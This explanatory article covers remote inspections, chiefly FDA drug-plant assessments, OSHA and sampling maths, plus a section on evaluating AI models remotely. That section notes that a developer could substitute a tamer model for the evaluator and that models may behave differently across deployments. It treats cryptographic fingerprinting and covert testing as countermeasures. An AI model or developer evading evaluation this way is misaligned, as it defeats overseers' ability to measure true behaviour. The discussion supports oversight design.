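# Remote audits, inspections, hearings and AI evaluations when physical access is restricted

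## What an inspector gains by being there

Remote audits, inspections, hearings and evaluations are procedures for reaching a finding about a place, a person or a system without going there. Many institutions began using them widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees the factories that make medicines for the American market, largely stopped its drug inspections in March 2020. It relied instead on tools it had seldom used before, such as foreign regulators' reports and records that manufacturers sent in, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. War, secrecy, distance and refusal of access also keep inspectors away. AI models are an unusual case because they are software and have no premises of their own to visit.

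"Inspector" here means anyone who checks another party's claims or conduct, including auditors and AI evaluators. The inspected party is the firm, state, laboratory or person being checked. A remote check is an audit, inspection or evaluation done without the inspector on site. How much is lost by working remotely depends on what the inspector would have gained from a visit.

### Four procedures and what each produces

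An audit compares evidence with requirements set beforehand. The standard definition, in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), requires the process to be systematic, independent and documented. Each comparison produces an audit finding of conformity or nonconformity, and the auditors then weigh all the findings together to reach an audit conclusion. If a company's rules require two signatures on every batch record, and an auditor pulls forty records and sees three with only one, that is a finding of nonconformity. The auditors leave the question of whether the company's quality system works to the audit conclusion.

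An inspection examines a particular thing or place to determine whether it meets requirements, which may be detailed or leave room for professional judgement. Authorities disagree about whether the inspector has to be there. *Inspection*, a lexicon entry that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted from an international standard, allows "direct or indirect observations", including the output of instruments. The 2026 edition of the FDA's Investigations Operations Manual describes an inspection as officers "physically entering" an establishment. A camera feed can therefore be part of an inspection under NIST's definition, while the FDA uses the term remote assessment for its remote work. If investigators have objections at the end of an FDA inspection, they give the firm's management a written list of observations. A longer report follows, then a classification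 that determines what the agency does next.

At a hearing, a judge or tribunal takes evidence and argument from the parties, makes findings of fact, and issues a ruling that binds the people concerned. Witnesses usually travel to the decision-maker, whereas an inspector goes to the site, and "presence" at a hearing means that the witnesses and the decision-maker are in the same room.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. It produces a measurement under stated conditions, such as the share of attempts in which a model completed a dangerous task. The result is a pass or a fail only if somebody has set a threshold.

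### A visit to a medicine factory

In November 2022 FDA investigators spent eleven days at a plant of Intas Pharmaceuticals in Sanand, India. Many of the findings in the resulting warning letter, FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), depended on someone being in the building. Being there let the investigators choose where to look, take staff by surprise, see things nobody had arranged for them to see, control instruments and original documents, talk to people privately, and make their authority visible.

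The choice of where to look mattered most at Intas, where investigators found bags of torn quality records under a stairwell, in a scrap room and on a truck outside. A guided tour would probably not have included any of these places. The FDA manual advises a walk-through as early as possible, so that what investigators notice can shape the rest of the inspection. A remote inspector sees only what the person holding the camera points it at. The inspector can regain some choice by directing that person live or picking rooms at random from a floor plan, but only among places the inspector already knows about, and a floor plan would not have shown the truck.

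An inspector who arrives unannounced can see a plant before its staff have time to tidy up. The FDA rarely announces domestic inspections, but it has generally given foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, which may let them fix problems before inspectors arrive, according to GAO testimony reported by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced visits abroad. It also said it had found serious deficiencies at foreign plants more than twice as often as at domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had been warned. That comparison can't isolate the effect of surprise, because the two groups of plants differ in other ways. A pilot programme in India and China could supply better evidence. By May 2024 it had covered 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025).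 But the FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, Pharma Manufacturing reported, so the size of the effect was not yet known.

It is hard to surprise a site with a remote check, because a video tour needs an appointment and someone to carry the camera. A remote inspector can still demand a particular record within the hour, or use equipment left on site that records all the time. Restrictions can remove surprise even when they allow visits, since an inspector who has to quarantine first gives the site notice. Whitlock, Renis and colleagues (2021), in *Impact Of Covid-19 Restrictions On Implementation Of Random And Unannounced Safeguards Activities*, reported that the pandemic particularly disrupted the random and short-notice inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the agency could not keep its access unpredictable.

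An inspector on site can also see what people do when nobody has staged it. At Intas, an investigator watched a production worker change the recorded time of an operation by hand. Others checked the plant's microbial monitoring, in which laboratory staff count the colonies that grow on sample plates from sterile areas. They recounted plates shortly after an analyst had read them, and their counts did not match the official record. In one batch, the analyst had counted two merged colonies as one, against the plant's own procedure, and the laboratory's identification instrument later showed two different species. The company had reported no result outside its action limits for its cleanest areas since January 2020, so a remote reviewer with all of those records would have seen no such result for nearly three years.

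A remote check could have caught other lapses. The FDA faulted the plant's quality staff for not comparing reported times with the times the system had originally logged, and a remote reviewer could have asked for that comparison. However, a remote reviewer cannot smell anything. Fierce Pharma's *Burn after reading* reports that when investigators opened a black bag from under the staircase, they noticed a strong chemical odour and found wet paper inside. The warning letter describes an analyst pouring acetic acid into a bin of balance printouts.

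An inspector who controls the instruments and handles the original documents does not have to take the inspected party's word for a reading. The FDA manual lists cameras, magnifiers, timing devices and radiation monitors among the equipment an investigator may need to bring. It also recommends holding original documents up to a light, which can reveal overwritten figures or writing under correction fluid that a scan may well lose. At Intas, the instrument that measured water content could store its data electronically, but the plant did not use that function, so no request for electronic files could have produced the printouts that investigators found destroyed in a rubbish bag. Where a plant does keep such files, raw instrument data with a tamper-evident log is a fair substitute. Samples sent to an independent laboratory are too, provided that someone trustworthy takes them.

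Private conversation produced some of the most damaging evidence in the case. One analyst told an investigator that he had weighed the same samples several times and had not reported all the results. Over a video link, the inspector cannot tell who else is in the room. Being there does not guarantee privacy either. The FDA has relied on translators supplied by the inspected firms, and investigators told the GAO that this raised doubts about the accuracy of what they heard, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. An independent interpreter, which the FDA has been piloting, helps in person and would help just as much on the telephone. A confidential line for employees who want to talk from home would also help.

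Being on site gives an inspector visible authority. In the United States, an FDA investigator shows credentials to the most senior person there and hands over a signed notice that lists the relevant law. If that person then blocks a door, the investigator can record a specific act of refusal, and if the investigator returns with a warrant, a further refusal may be contempt of court. Over a remote connection, obstruction can look like a slow upload or an absent colleague. The best replacement for visible authority is probably a law that penalizes unexplained delay. US law has such a rule for drug and device inspections, under which the FDA may treat a delay in producing records much like a refusal if there is no reasonable explanation.

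Inspectors differ in how they use the opportunities that being on site gives them. In June 2024 members of Congress complained of "tremendous variation" among FDA inspectors abroad, some of whom consistently found problems while others found none, according to ECA Academy's *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* (2024). Travel can also make inspectors dependent on their hosts. In its 2025 announcement, the FDA said it planned to clarify that its investigators should refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. A remote check should therefore be compared with the visit that would otherwise have happened, which may be one announced in advance and conducted through the company's own interpreter. ISO's specification on remote auditing (2024) still presents remote methods as a tool for auditors, not a replacement for going to the site.

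### Why inspectors stay away

Disease is a familiar reason inspectors can't visit a site. By April 2022 the FDA had resumed unannounced inspections in India but not in China, where local COVID-19 rules prevented them, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. War also restricts access, and the FDA manual lists war-affected areas among the threats that should make an investigator leave. Inspectors are limited abroad too because an agency's powers mostly end at its own border. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) explains that before the pilot, the FDA had avoided surprise visits abroad partly because some economic zones require an escort and transport in remote areas is unreliable.

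Much of what is called restricted access is due to cost and a shortage of people willing to travel constantly for work. In fiscal year 2019, before the pandemic, the FDA had about 4,200 drug plants on its list and carried out about 1,700 inspections. In 2023, with travel open again, it carried out 36% fewer than in 2019. GAO attributes part of the fall to investigators leaving faster than the agency could hire them.

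The remaining reasons, secrecy and refusal, come from the inspected party or its government. A neutral restriction is a limit on access that the inspected party did not cause, such as a pandemic or a budget cut. An imposed restriction is one set by the inspected party or by a state that favours it. Some restrictions are hard to classify. A quarantine order is neutral for a factory unless officials apply it to foreign inspectors and exempt everyone else. Members of Congress similarly feared that China's national security law could obstruct FDA inspections. A neutral restriction can also become an imposed one, for example if the border reopens after a pandemic and the factory still refuses to admit inspectors.

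### What a refusal is worth as evidence

A restriction is evidence about the inspected party only to the extent that parties with something to hide are more likely to cause it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 factories conceal serious violations. Thirty of those refuse a visit, and so do 90 of the 900 clean factories. Violators account for 30 of the 120 refusals, so a refusal should raise an inspector's suspicion of a factory from 10% to 25%, though most of the factories that refuse are clean. A closed border stops visits to both kinds of factory alike, so an inspector's suspicion should stay at 10%.

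A refusal is weaker evidence of wrongdoing the more often innocent parties also refuse. They may be protecting trade secrets or following cautious legal advice. The FDA manual warns investigators that hostility in an interview often comes from fear, timidity or earlier bad encounters with law enforcement. It also says that a company has not refused inspection if it withholds information the law does not require, such as a formulation or a list of shipments. In an industry where everyone guards such information, one more company doing so means very little. Refusal is stronger evidence when a plant opens every room but one, and weaker when it turns down a visit but offers a strong substitute. If a state forbids the visit, the ban may reveal a good deal about the state but almost nothing about the particular factory.

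The law can punish a company for refusing an inspection without inferring that it did anything wrong. Under American law, refusing an inspection may cause a drug to count as "adulterated", as drugs from plants with bad manufacturing practice do, even if nobody has tested the tablets. On the most sensible reading, the rule exists so that a company with bad records cannot do better by keeping investigators out than by letting them see the records. Food law goes further, and lets the FDA turn away imports when either the owner of a foreign plant or its government refuses entry. Such a penalty can be justified even where the refusal would be weak evidence of wrongdoing.

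### Presence when the thing inspected is software

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it on servers in a data centre. The developer's staff reach it over a network. An evaluator who travelled to the data centre would see racks of machines but would still have to use a terminal to reach the model, as the staff do. The ISO guidelines already allow for something similar in the "virtual location", an online environment where people work regardless of where they are.

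For a model, presence has to mean having what a factory visit gives an inspector. Choice of where to look becomes the freedom to write one's own tests and, with deeper access, to examine the model's internal computations. Surprise might mean testing through an ordinary customer account, so that the developer does not know which queries are the test. Unprompted observation becomes access to records of what the model does in real use. These records matter because a model may behave differently from one deployment to another, as *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) points out. Control over instruments means running the test on equipment, or at least with code, that the developer cannot secretly alter. Private conversation and visible authority hardly change, since AI companies have offices and employees, and visiting them is about as useful for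 these purposes as visiting a factory.

Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format, mainly because it allows full control over who can access the weights and training data, which lowers the risk of theft. Much of that benefit goes to the developer, whereas at Intas the inspector gained by being there. Tlaie and Farrell also judged on-site evaluation unfeasible at the time of writing, except under voluntary arrangements. AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, and states may see foreign evaluators as an intrusion on their sovereignty and a cover for espionage.

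They also note that a remote evaluator has difficulty confirming that the model under test is the one the developer originally provided, since the developer could substitute a tamer version. Visiting the data centre would not settle this by itself, because nobody can identify a model's weights by looking at a server. The evaluator would need a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file and reason to believe that the machine answering the questions was using that file.

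## When a remote check may replace a visit

An inspector considering a remote check in place of a visit must first establish what the law lets them demand remotely. The FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on this decision for the companies it regulates. The guidance is not binding on the FDA or the companies, but some of the underlying statutes are.

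The FDA defines a remote regulatory assessment as an entirely remote examination of an establishment or its records to evaluate whether the establishment complies with FDA requirements. Staff may request documents, hold video meetings, look through a database with read-only access, or watch live or recorded video of a production line. Routine correspondence, such as a message telling a company that its new drug application lacks information, doesn't count.

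### What the law lets an inspector demand

Some of these assessments are mandatory. Since 2012 the FDA has been able to demand from drug manufacturers any record it could have inspected on site, either before a visit or instead of one. In 2022 Congress extended this power to medical device makers and to sites that do research the FDA oversees. The agency may give a plant 15 days to respond, or 30 if the records need translating. Food importers have a separate duty to send the FDA records of how they check their foreign suppliers, which it generally expects within 72 hours.

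Other remote assessments are voluntary, including any that use live video. A drug plant that must hand over its batch records may still decline to show, on video, the room where it made the batch. GAO found that this division makes even the mandatory reviews clumsier. Companies and investigators mostly communicated by email, sometimes over several rounds, and all six industry groups GAO interviewed thought a phone call or video meeting would make the process more efficient. But FDA officials said adding a live conversation would turn a mandatory records review into a voluntary evaluation. One investigator said colleagues were reluctant to add one because the company could then decline.

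The same gap gives inspectors less power during a video tour. The FDA can take regulatory action if a company stops an investigator from photographing a machine during a visit, but not if the company refuses to turn the camera towards that machine on a virtual tour. In its budget requests for fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025, the FDA asked for the power to require interactive evaluations.

A remote assessment also has a different legal status from an inspection. For a remote assessment, the FDA issues neither the formal notice that opens an inspection nor the formal list of observations that closes one. It may instead give the company an informal written list, which can become public under freedom of information law. What staff learn remotely can still support a warning letter, a block on imports or a decision not to approve a drug. If an inspection follows, investigators must confirm a remote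 observation on site before adding it to the formal list. Food importers are an exception, because the FDA treats its requests for their supplier records as functioning like inspections and has a form for the resulting observations.

### Which sites and which questions

Once the legal position is clear, the FDA assesses the site's risk. It may consider the site's location and inspection history, the complexity of its products and processes, and any travel restrictions. The guidance doesn't assign weights to these factors, and the agency's programmes may each assess risk differently. Companies can't request a remote assessment in place of a visit. This discretion lets the FDA respond to circumstances, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the agency chose well in a particular case.

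A good record is probably the best reason to accept a remote check. If investigators have recently visited a plant and found it sound, the remote check only has to establish whether anything important has changed. All ten current and former investigators whom GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances, such as the review of a drug application from a plant with a good compliance history. FDA officials said they planned to use remote interactive evaluations more often for such applications.

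A record loses value with time, though. GAO found that the pandemic had increased the number of plants that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected in the past five years. Also, if a good record qualifies a plant for a remote check, and the result of that check then counts towards the record, the plant could keep qualifying for years on the basis of a single old visit. An agency can prevent this by counting only visits towards the record, or by limiting the number of consecutive remote checks.

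High risk is harder to handle because it is a reason both to visit and to check remotely. The FDA has more reason to visit when a product is complex and sterile, but if nobody can travel, it also has more reason to check something remotely at once.

The inspector also has to ask whether a remote method can answer the question. Documents may be enough to show whether a company has a testing programme. In 2020 the FDA found a sharp increase in hand sanitizers that were labelled as containing ethanol but tested positive for contaminants such as methanol, a poison. It sent manufacturers about 700 records requests to find out whether they were doing the required tests. It sent about 170 more in 2022 and 2023, when contaminated cough, allergy and pain medicines were associated with more than 300 deaths outside the United States, mostly of young children. Some companies did not respond or responded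 inadequately. The FDA issued warning letters and placed manufacturers on import alert, a notice to its staff that they have enough evidence to detain a company's products at the border.

Those requests worked because failing to produce adequate testing records gave the FDA grounds to act. They would have been much less useful against a company that invented its test results, or one that tore up the bad ones, as happened at Intas. A remote check is therefore better at finding companies that never set up a required control than companies that falsify their records.

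Regulators disagree about whether documents alone can replace an inspection. Officials from the European Union and the United Kingdom told GAO that they rely on documents in place of an inspection only alongside other regulators' inspection reports or as part of an interactive evaluation. Two of the seven foreign regulators that GAO interviewed may accept documents in place of certain low-risk inspections, such as those after some kinds of manufacturing change. The FDA relied heavily on documents during the pandemic. In fiscal year 2021 it carried out nearly 600 remote records reviews to gather information that it would normally have collected during an inspection, but it carried out only nine interactive evaluations of drug plants in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The law probably explains part of that difference, since the FDA could compel companies to send records but not to appear on video.

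### Feasibility, consent and failure

Even when a question suits a remote check, the equipment may not be good enough to answer it. The FDA wants a connection that lets its staff follow tasks such as sterile handling, weighing materials and cleaning equipment, and it may ask about cameras, internet access and security beforehand. Some of the plants it evaluated during the pandemic had areas with no Wi-Fi, or with thick walls and machinery that interfered with the signal. For plants in Asia, FDA staff in the United States also had to work in the middle of the night.

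For a voluntary assessment, the FDA also needs consent. It tells the company the purpose and planned scope, explains that the company may refuse, and tries to get agreement in writing. The company can withdraw partway through. The FDA will not take enforcement action solely because a company declined, and declining does not count as refusing entry. The FDA may inspect instead, and the company can't opt out of an inspection.

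This threat is weak when investigators cannot travel. The pressure to consent then comes mainly from what the company wants from the FDA. A company waiting for approval of a new drug has a strong reason to cooperate, because the agency may take longer to decide without the information. A company whose drug is already on sale has much less to gain. All nine of the FDA's interactive evaluations concerned a pending application or a request for emergency authorization.

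When an assessment is mandatory, the FDA may treat silence, withdrawal or a refusal to provide records as declining to take part. A company that refuses a records request may be breaking the law, and if a food importer refuses, the FDA may turn its food away at the border.

Certification auditors, who check companies against ISO standards, work under a contract with the company and have no power of entry, so they need the company's agreement for a visit as well as for a video call. A company that refuses risks losing its certificate but does not face a regulator's penalties, and no statute enforces ISO's specification on remote auditing.

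If the video does not show enough, the FDA may use other tools, or end the assessment and consider an inspection. The guidance sets no deadline for that inspection. A new drug will usually stay off the market until the FDA has the information it needs, so a failed remote check delays the drug but exposes nobody to it. If the drug is already on the market, patients keep taking it while the agency decides what to do next. Remote checks of marketed drugs therefore need a firmer plan for failure, such as a date by which someone will visit the site or the product will face import restrictions.

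A remote check may lead to a visit even when it succeeds. When the FDA takes regulatory action based on a remote assessment, it generally inspects the site afterwards to confirm that the company has corrected the problem, though it may sometimes decide a second remote assessment is enough.

### Keeping oversight going in an emergency

The original argument for remote checks was that some oversight is better than none when nobody can travel. FDA inspections of drug plants had fallen greatly, according to GAO's counts by fiscal year.

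| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections | Domestic inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

From March to September 2020, the FDA conducted only three foreign inspections, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA, GMP Inspections and COVID-19*. Inspections in India, which had 592 plants on the FDA's list as of January 2024, fell from 305 in fiscal year 2019 to nine in fiscal year 2021.

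Remote reviews filled only part of this gap. Even if each of the nearly 600 records reviews in fiscal year 2021 had counted as an inspection, the total would still have been about 42% below the number of inspections in 2019. GAO judged that the alternative tools were neither a comprehensive nor a long-term substitute for inspections, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA's future inspection plans need to address issues presented by COVID-19 backlog*.

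It is difficult to say how much the FDA missed. In fiscal year 2021, 30% of its inspections ended in the most serious classification, up from 13% in 2019, probably because the agency concentrated on plants it already had reason to suspect. Given the total number of inspections each year, that works out to roughly 110 seriously deficient plants in 2021 and 217 in 2019. Some of the difference must be plants with serious problems that nobody visited. Records reviews may have caught a few of them, but the figures do not show how many.

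GAO told Congress in March 2021 that the FDA had failed to complete more than 1,000 of the inspections planned for fiscal year 2020. GAO had recommended that the agency plan for the backlog and fully assess its alternative tools, and the FDA agreed to both. By November 2024, GAO considered the first recommendation implemented and the second partly met.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States, suspended most of its planned on-site inspections in 2020 and switched mainly to telephone, video and email. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, in *COVID-19* (2021), compared 1 February to 26 October 2020 with the same period in 2019. Complaints rose by 15%, from 20,391 to 23,447, while inspections fell by 50%, from 26,174 to 13,010. OSHA's data system did not distinguish remote inspections from on-site ones,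 so the fall is in the combined total, and switching to remote work did not prevent it.

The inspector general concluded that workers were at increased risk because hazards might go unnoticed or uncorrected for longer. This concern was based partly on a 2017 audit, which found that in about a third of the citations reviewed, employers had fixed the hazard during the inspection or within 24 hours of OSHA identifying it. An inspector on site can wait while someone fits a missing machine guard. But the 2021 report did not measure any additional injuries, and it used OSHA figures that had not been audited. It also could not separate the effect of inspecting remotely from the effect of inspecting half as often. OSHA accepted all four of the report's recommendations, including one to compare how often and how quickly remote and on-site inspections identified hazards and got them fixed. OSHA also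 began labelling its remote COVID-19 inspections, including past ones back to February 2020.

*COVID-19* (2022), a follow-up audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, gives some evidence on the remote method itself, and its results are less bleak. The audit randomly sampled 66 closed COVID-19 inspections and checked whether employers had sent all the documents OSHA requested to show that they had dealt with the alleged hazard. The documents were incomplete in 7 of the 43 remote inspections (16%) and 6 of the 23 on-site ones (26%). The sample is too small to show that remote inspections were better documented, and a missing document matters more when the inspector has not seen the workplace. OSHA rejected a recommendation to track requested documents because, it said, inspectors can also rule out a hazard through physical inspection and interviews, and the auditors had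 not shown that the gaps made inspections less effective. This reply defends the on-site cases better than the remote ones, because remote inspectors cannot physically inspect the workplace.

The auditors also surveyed OSHA's 710 inspectors, of whom 235 replied. Of those, 26% said remote inspections had let them protect workers less effectively than on-site inspections did before the pandemic, 36% said equally effectively and 11% said more effectively. The question did not apply to the rest. Nearly two-thirds of those who could make the comparison therefore thought remote inspection was at least as good. These are only the opinions of the third of inspectors who chose to respond, and an inspector can't know about a hazard that the camera never showed. Still, they are some evidence against assuming that every remote workplace inspection was poor.

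### Triage, cost and reach

The other arguments for remote checks apply even without an emergency. The best supported is triage, using a quick check to decide where to send people. The FDA has requested records from plants it had never inspected to find out whether they needed an inspection, and from about 50 others to help investigators prepare for a planned visit. A mistake at this stage is less serious than a mistake in a final verdict, provided that plants whose records look fine still have some chance of a visit.

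A remote check saves on travel but may not save staff time, which weakens the cost argument for replacing a visit. FDA officials told GAO that a remote assessment takes about as long as an inspection when it is meant to gather the same information, and that largely the same investigators do both. For the same hours, officials said they would prefer to be on site. The FDA also argues, plausibly, that reading records in advance shortens the visit that follows. As of May 2024, it was still drafting a proposal to try this more widely and measure the results.

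Less travel could also help the FDA keep its investigators, because travel is one reason they leave. The FDA had 51 vacancies for drug investigators in June 2024, up from 25 in November 2021, and GAO recommended plans to deal with travel, workload and work-life balance. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, agreed and said it would set up a committee.

Remote checks can cover places where an agency can't send staff. Before the pandemic, the FDA had used records reviews for ten plants that it would not routinely inspect because of travel warnings. But demanding records from a foreign company works only if the company wants to keep selling to Americans, and companies can refuse a voluntary video tour.

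### After the emergency

The FDA's power to demand drug makers' records never depended on the pandemic, but the agency introduced the interactive evaluations in April 2021 for the duration of the public health emergency. In its 2025 guidance, the FDA says remote assessments have proved useful outside the pandemic and have helped verify corrections, prompted inspections and supported timely approvals. It does not say how often they did so or how often they missed something. In the notice announcing the guidance, the FDA classifies it as "deregulatory in nature", which has no bearing on whether a remote check finds violations.

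The FDA's plans are more cautious than the guidance requires. The guidance lets it start or request a remote assessment whenever it considers one appropriate. But its officials told GAO that they did not intend to use records reviews routinely in place of surveillance inspections, the regular checks on drugs already on sale, unless travel became limited again. Six of the seven foreign regulators in GAO's study used interactive evaluations during the pandemic, and all six cut back when they could travel again.

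The greater temptation to replace visits with remote checks now comes from a shortage of investigators. The FDA has considered using remote assessments to relieve that shortage, but the argument for using them in an emergency does not apply here. In 2020 the alternative to a remote check was often no check at all, and everyone expected the restriction to end. A staffing shortage has no clear end date, and an investigator could often have spent the hours used for a remote assessment on a visit. An agency that wants to rely on remote checks because it is short of staff needs evidence that they find enough of what a visit would find.

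The FDA could collect some of that evidence fairly cheaply. It planned to request records ahead of some announced foreign inspections in fiscal year 2025. One reviewer could write down conclusions from the records alone, and a different investigator could then inspect the plant without seeing those conclusions. The agency could then count what the remote review missed.

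## Video tours and shared records

A live remote check adds to a review of records by letting reviewers watch the work as it happens and question people. The FDA's *Remote Interactive Evaluations of Drug Manufacturing and Bioresearch Monitoring Facilities* (2023), a draft guidance for drug plants and for sites that do research on drugs, describes the steps in detail. The company holds the camera and may stop at any point.

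### From the first request to the closing meeting

The FDA starts by writing to or phoning the plant's registered contact. Once the company agrees, the two sides hold a short planning meeting about scope, schedule, translation and what the FDA expects from the walk-through. They also check the internet signal throughout the plant. The FDA sets this agenda, but the company learns it in advance and can roughly predict where the camera will go.

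Clinical trial monitors give similar notice. During the pandemic, the Australasian Kidney Trials Network told hospitals beforehand which topics each remote monitoring call would cover, according to *Conducting clinical trials during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The notice made the calls more productive, though it would also help a hospital that wanted to hide something. The calls were generally shorter than the time staff had spent with monitors on site.

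The company usually provides documents before the tour. The FDA may ask for the records of particular batches, or for a summary of every batch made and what became of it. The company finds the records the FDA has chosen, scans them and, if necessary, has them translated. The FDA wants a statement that the translation is complete and accurate, with the translator's name and qualifications where applicable.

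An inspector's control over a search of electronic records depends on who operates the database. With read-only access, the inspector types the searches. In a screen-sharing session, an employee types them while the inspector watches, but the inspector can still ask the employee to remove a filter or open an entry that nobody expected to show. If the company runs a query and sends only the output, the inspector can't tell what the query left out. *Research monitoring practices in critical care research*, a survey, found that 16 of the 30 academic units that monitored clinical trials remotely used screen sharing, and 15 had documents uploaded to online storage.

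The FDA hosts the live tour on its own video platform for security reasons, but it can't supply the plant with a camera, so the company controls the camera, the microphone and the person walking through the plant. The tour usually takes place during the plant's normal business hours, and the FDA expects the plant to be running as far as possible. If a company wants approval for a biological medicine, the FDA will usually expect live video of the manufacturing steps in the application. It may accept recorded video for other purposes.

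The FDA generally does not record these sessions, although it may ask for copies of records it saw on screen. RAPS reported that, in related guidance, the FDA agreed not to record video sessions with its remote experts after the Parenteral Drug Association, an industry group, objected that much of what the FDA reviews is proprietary. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but without a recording, a second reviewer cannot check what the first one saw, and investigators who visit later cannot compare the room with what the camera showed. As a compromise, the company could keep the recording and give the FDA a cryptographic fingerprint of the file when the call ends. The FDA could then detect any later edits, though the company would also have to be required to produce the file on request.

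The FDA schedules staff interviews through the plant's contact, so managers know who will speak and when. The plant may also have to provide the translator. An inspector can regain some control by asking for whoever worked a particular job and shift, such as the person who ran the second filling line last Tuesday night, instead of accepting the company's choice. Asking two employees the same question in back-to-back calls gives them less time to compare answers. Neither method makes the interview private. Video may also affect how truthful a person seems, which matters most at hearings.

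The evaluation ends in a meeting with the plant's management, where the FDA usually presents a written list of observations, which it selects. It encourages the company to reply in writing within 15 US business days and will generally consider a reply sent by then before taking further action. When it can, the FDA also gives spoken updates during the evaluation to avoid surprises and misunderstandings. These are fair to an honest plant, which can explain a misread gauge the same day, but a dishonest plant can learn from them what the FDA has noticed while there is still time to hide related evidence. An inspector who suspects concealment should probably obtain the related records before mentioning the problem.

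### How a tour can mislead

A company can clean, repair and staff an area specially for a video tour, so the inspector usually directs the camera. The camera operator begins each room with a slow turn from the doorway, and the inspector names the next room only when the camera is back in the corridor. This leaves the company only a few minutes to prepare, but a colleague could still phone ahead to have someone lock a cupboard or carry out a bag. The tour also shows only one day, so records from ordinary days, chosen by the inspector, are better evidence of how the plant usually runs.

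A camera operator can avoid showing a defect without refusing any request, by panning quickly past a corroded joint or keeping it just out of frame. The inspector can ask the operator to go back, hold still and put a ruler beside the joint, but only after suspecting a problem there. An inspector in the room might have noticed the joint while looking at something else. A second camera with a wide view would allow some of those chance sightings, but the company would control that camera too.

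The company could also present a recording as live, or use software to alter or generate the picture. The inspector can expose a recording fairly easily by picking a word during the call and having the operator write it on a card and hold it next to a gauge. This test is weaker against software that alters live video, which might leave the card unchanged and replace the digits on the gauge.

Location and time checks make a substitution harder. The operator can start at the street sign and walk in without interrupting the feed, passing a wall clock on the way. A location tag from the operator's phone adds little, because the company controls the phone. Comparing the video with a separate record of the same event works better. If the video shows a laboratory balance reading 12.41 grams at 10:32, the balance's log should show the same reading for that minute, so a forger would have to change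 both. Even if they match, the inspector learns only that the balance gave that reading, and nothing about samples weighed the week before.

For those earlier samples, the inspector depends on records, which the company may have altered. The best check is the original system log, which lists who entered or changed a value and when. The log is of little use if the company's administrator can switch it off or reset the clock. The inspector could check a paper original for overwriting by having an employee hold it up to a lamp on camera.

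Inspectors can look for signs of destroyed records, like the torn ones at Intas, by checking quantities. If a laboratory used 500 sample plates in a month and has results for 430, it should be able to account for the other 70. A company that also falsified its stock records would pass this check.

A poor connection can be accidental or deliberate, and the inspector often can't tell which. The signal check at the planning stage helps, because losing the picture in a room that tested well is more suspicious than losing it in a basement with thick walls. In a known dead spot, staff can film the room and send the file, though this gives them a chance to edit it. If the inspector never gets an adequate view, the final report should list the room as unexamined so that nobody later assumes it was free of problems.

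Video transmits sound poorly and cannot transmit smell. Conferencing software often filters out background noise, which in a factory may include the grinding of a worn bearing, so the operator should switch the filter off. A gas detector can substitute for the inspector's sense of smell only for the gases it was built to detect. The inspector has to check for any other smell on a later visit, and it may have gone by then.

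Some of these problems are reasons not to attempt a remote check. In 2020, when American nuclear operators could not travel to check components at their suppliers' factories, the Electric Power Research Institute published guidance on checking them remotely. The guidance included criteria for deciding which checks could be done remotely, according to World Nuclear News' *Pandemic drives plant operators to employ remote checks*.

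### Random requests and the chance of finding a defect

An inspector who cannot look at everything can ask for items at random. Suppose a share *d* of a plant's batch records is defective, and the inspector draws *n* of them. The chance that any one draw is sound is 1 − *d*. If the draws are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *d*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of drawing at least one defective record is whatever remains:

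1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If 5% of records are defective and the inspector draws 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one defect is about 95%, because 0.95^60 is about 0.05. This formula assumes a large set of records. The chance is slightly higher in a small set. For example, it is about 97% if the inspector draws 60 different records from a set of 200 that contains ten defective ones.

This calculation also assumes that the inspector recognizes every defective record drawn. If the company has disguised four out of five defective records, only 1% of all records look defective, and the chance falls to about 45%. The inspector would need about 300 draws to get back to 95%. If the company chooses the records itself and sends only clean ones, the chance is zero no matter how many it sends.

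| What happens to the defects | Share of draws that reveal a defect | Chance of finding at least one in 60 draws |
|---|---|---|
| All are visible | 5% | 95% |
| A poor image hides half | 2.5% | 78% |
| The company disguises four in five | 1% | 45% |
| The company picks only clean items | 0% | 0% |

A blurred picture and a deliberate disguise therefore have the same effect in the formula. In practice, blur is easier to handle because the inspector can measure it by asking the operator to film a few known defects and counting how many are recognizable, but has no similar test for how much a company has disguised.

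If the company chooses 50 of the 60 items to save time, only the inspector's ten random draws count towards the calculation, and they give a 40% chance of finding a defect. Sixty pages from a single night shift are also a poor substitute for 60 from the whole year, since one careless or dishonest supervisor may be responsible for all the defects.

Random selection protects the inspector only until the company learns which items were drawn. A plant with 15 days to produce 60 named records has time to correct them, so the chance of finding a defect could be close to zero even though the selection was random. For records that a company could rewrite, the inspector should make the draw during the live session and ask to see each original within minutes. However, a company can refuse the FDA's request for a live session.

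The inspector also needs a complete list of batches to choose from, because a batch missing from the list cannot be selected. The company usually supplies this list. The inspector can look for missing batches by comparing it with records the company would find harder to change, such as customers' delivery records or purchases of raw material.

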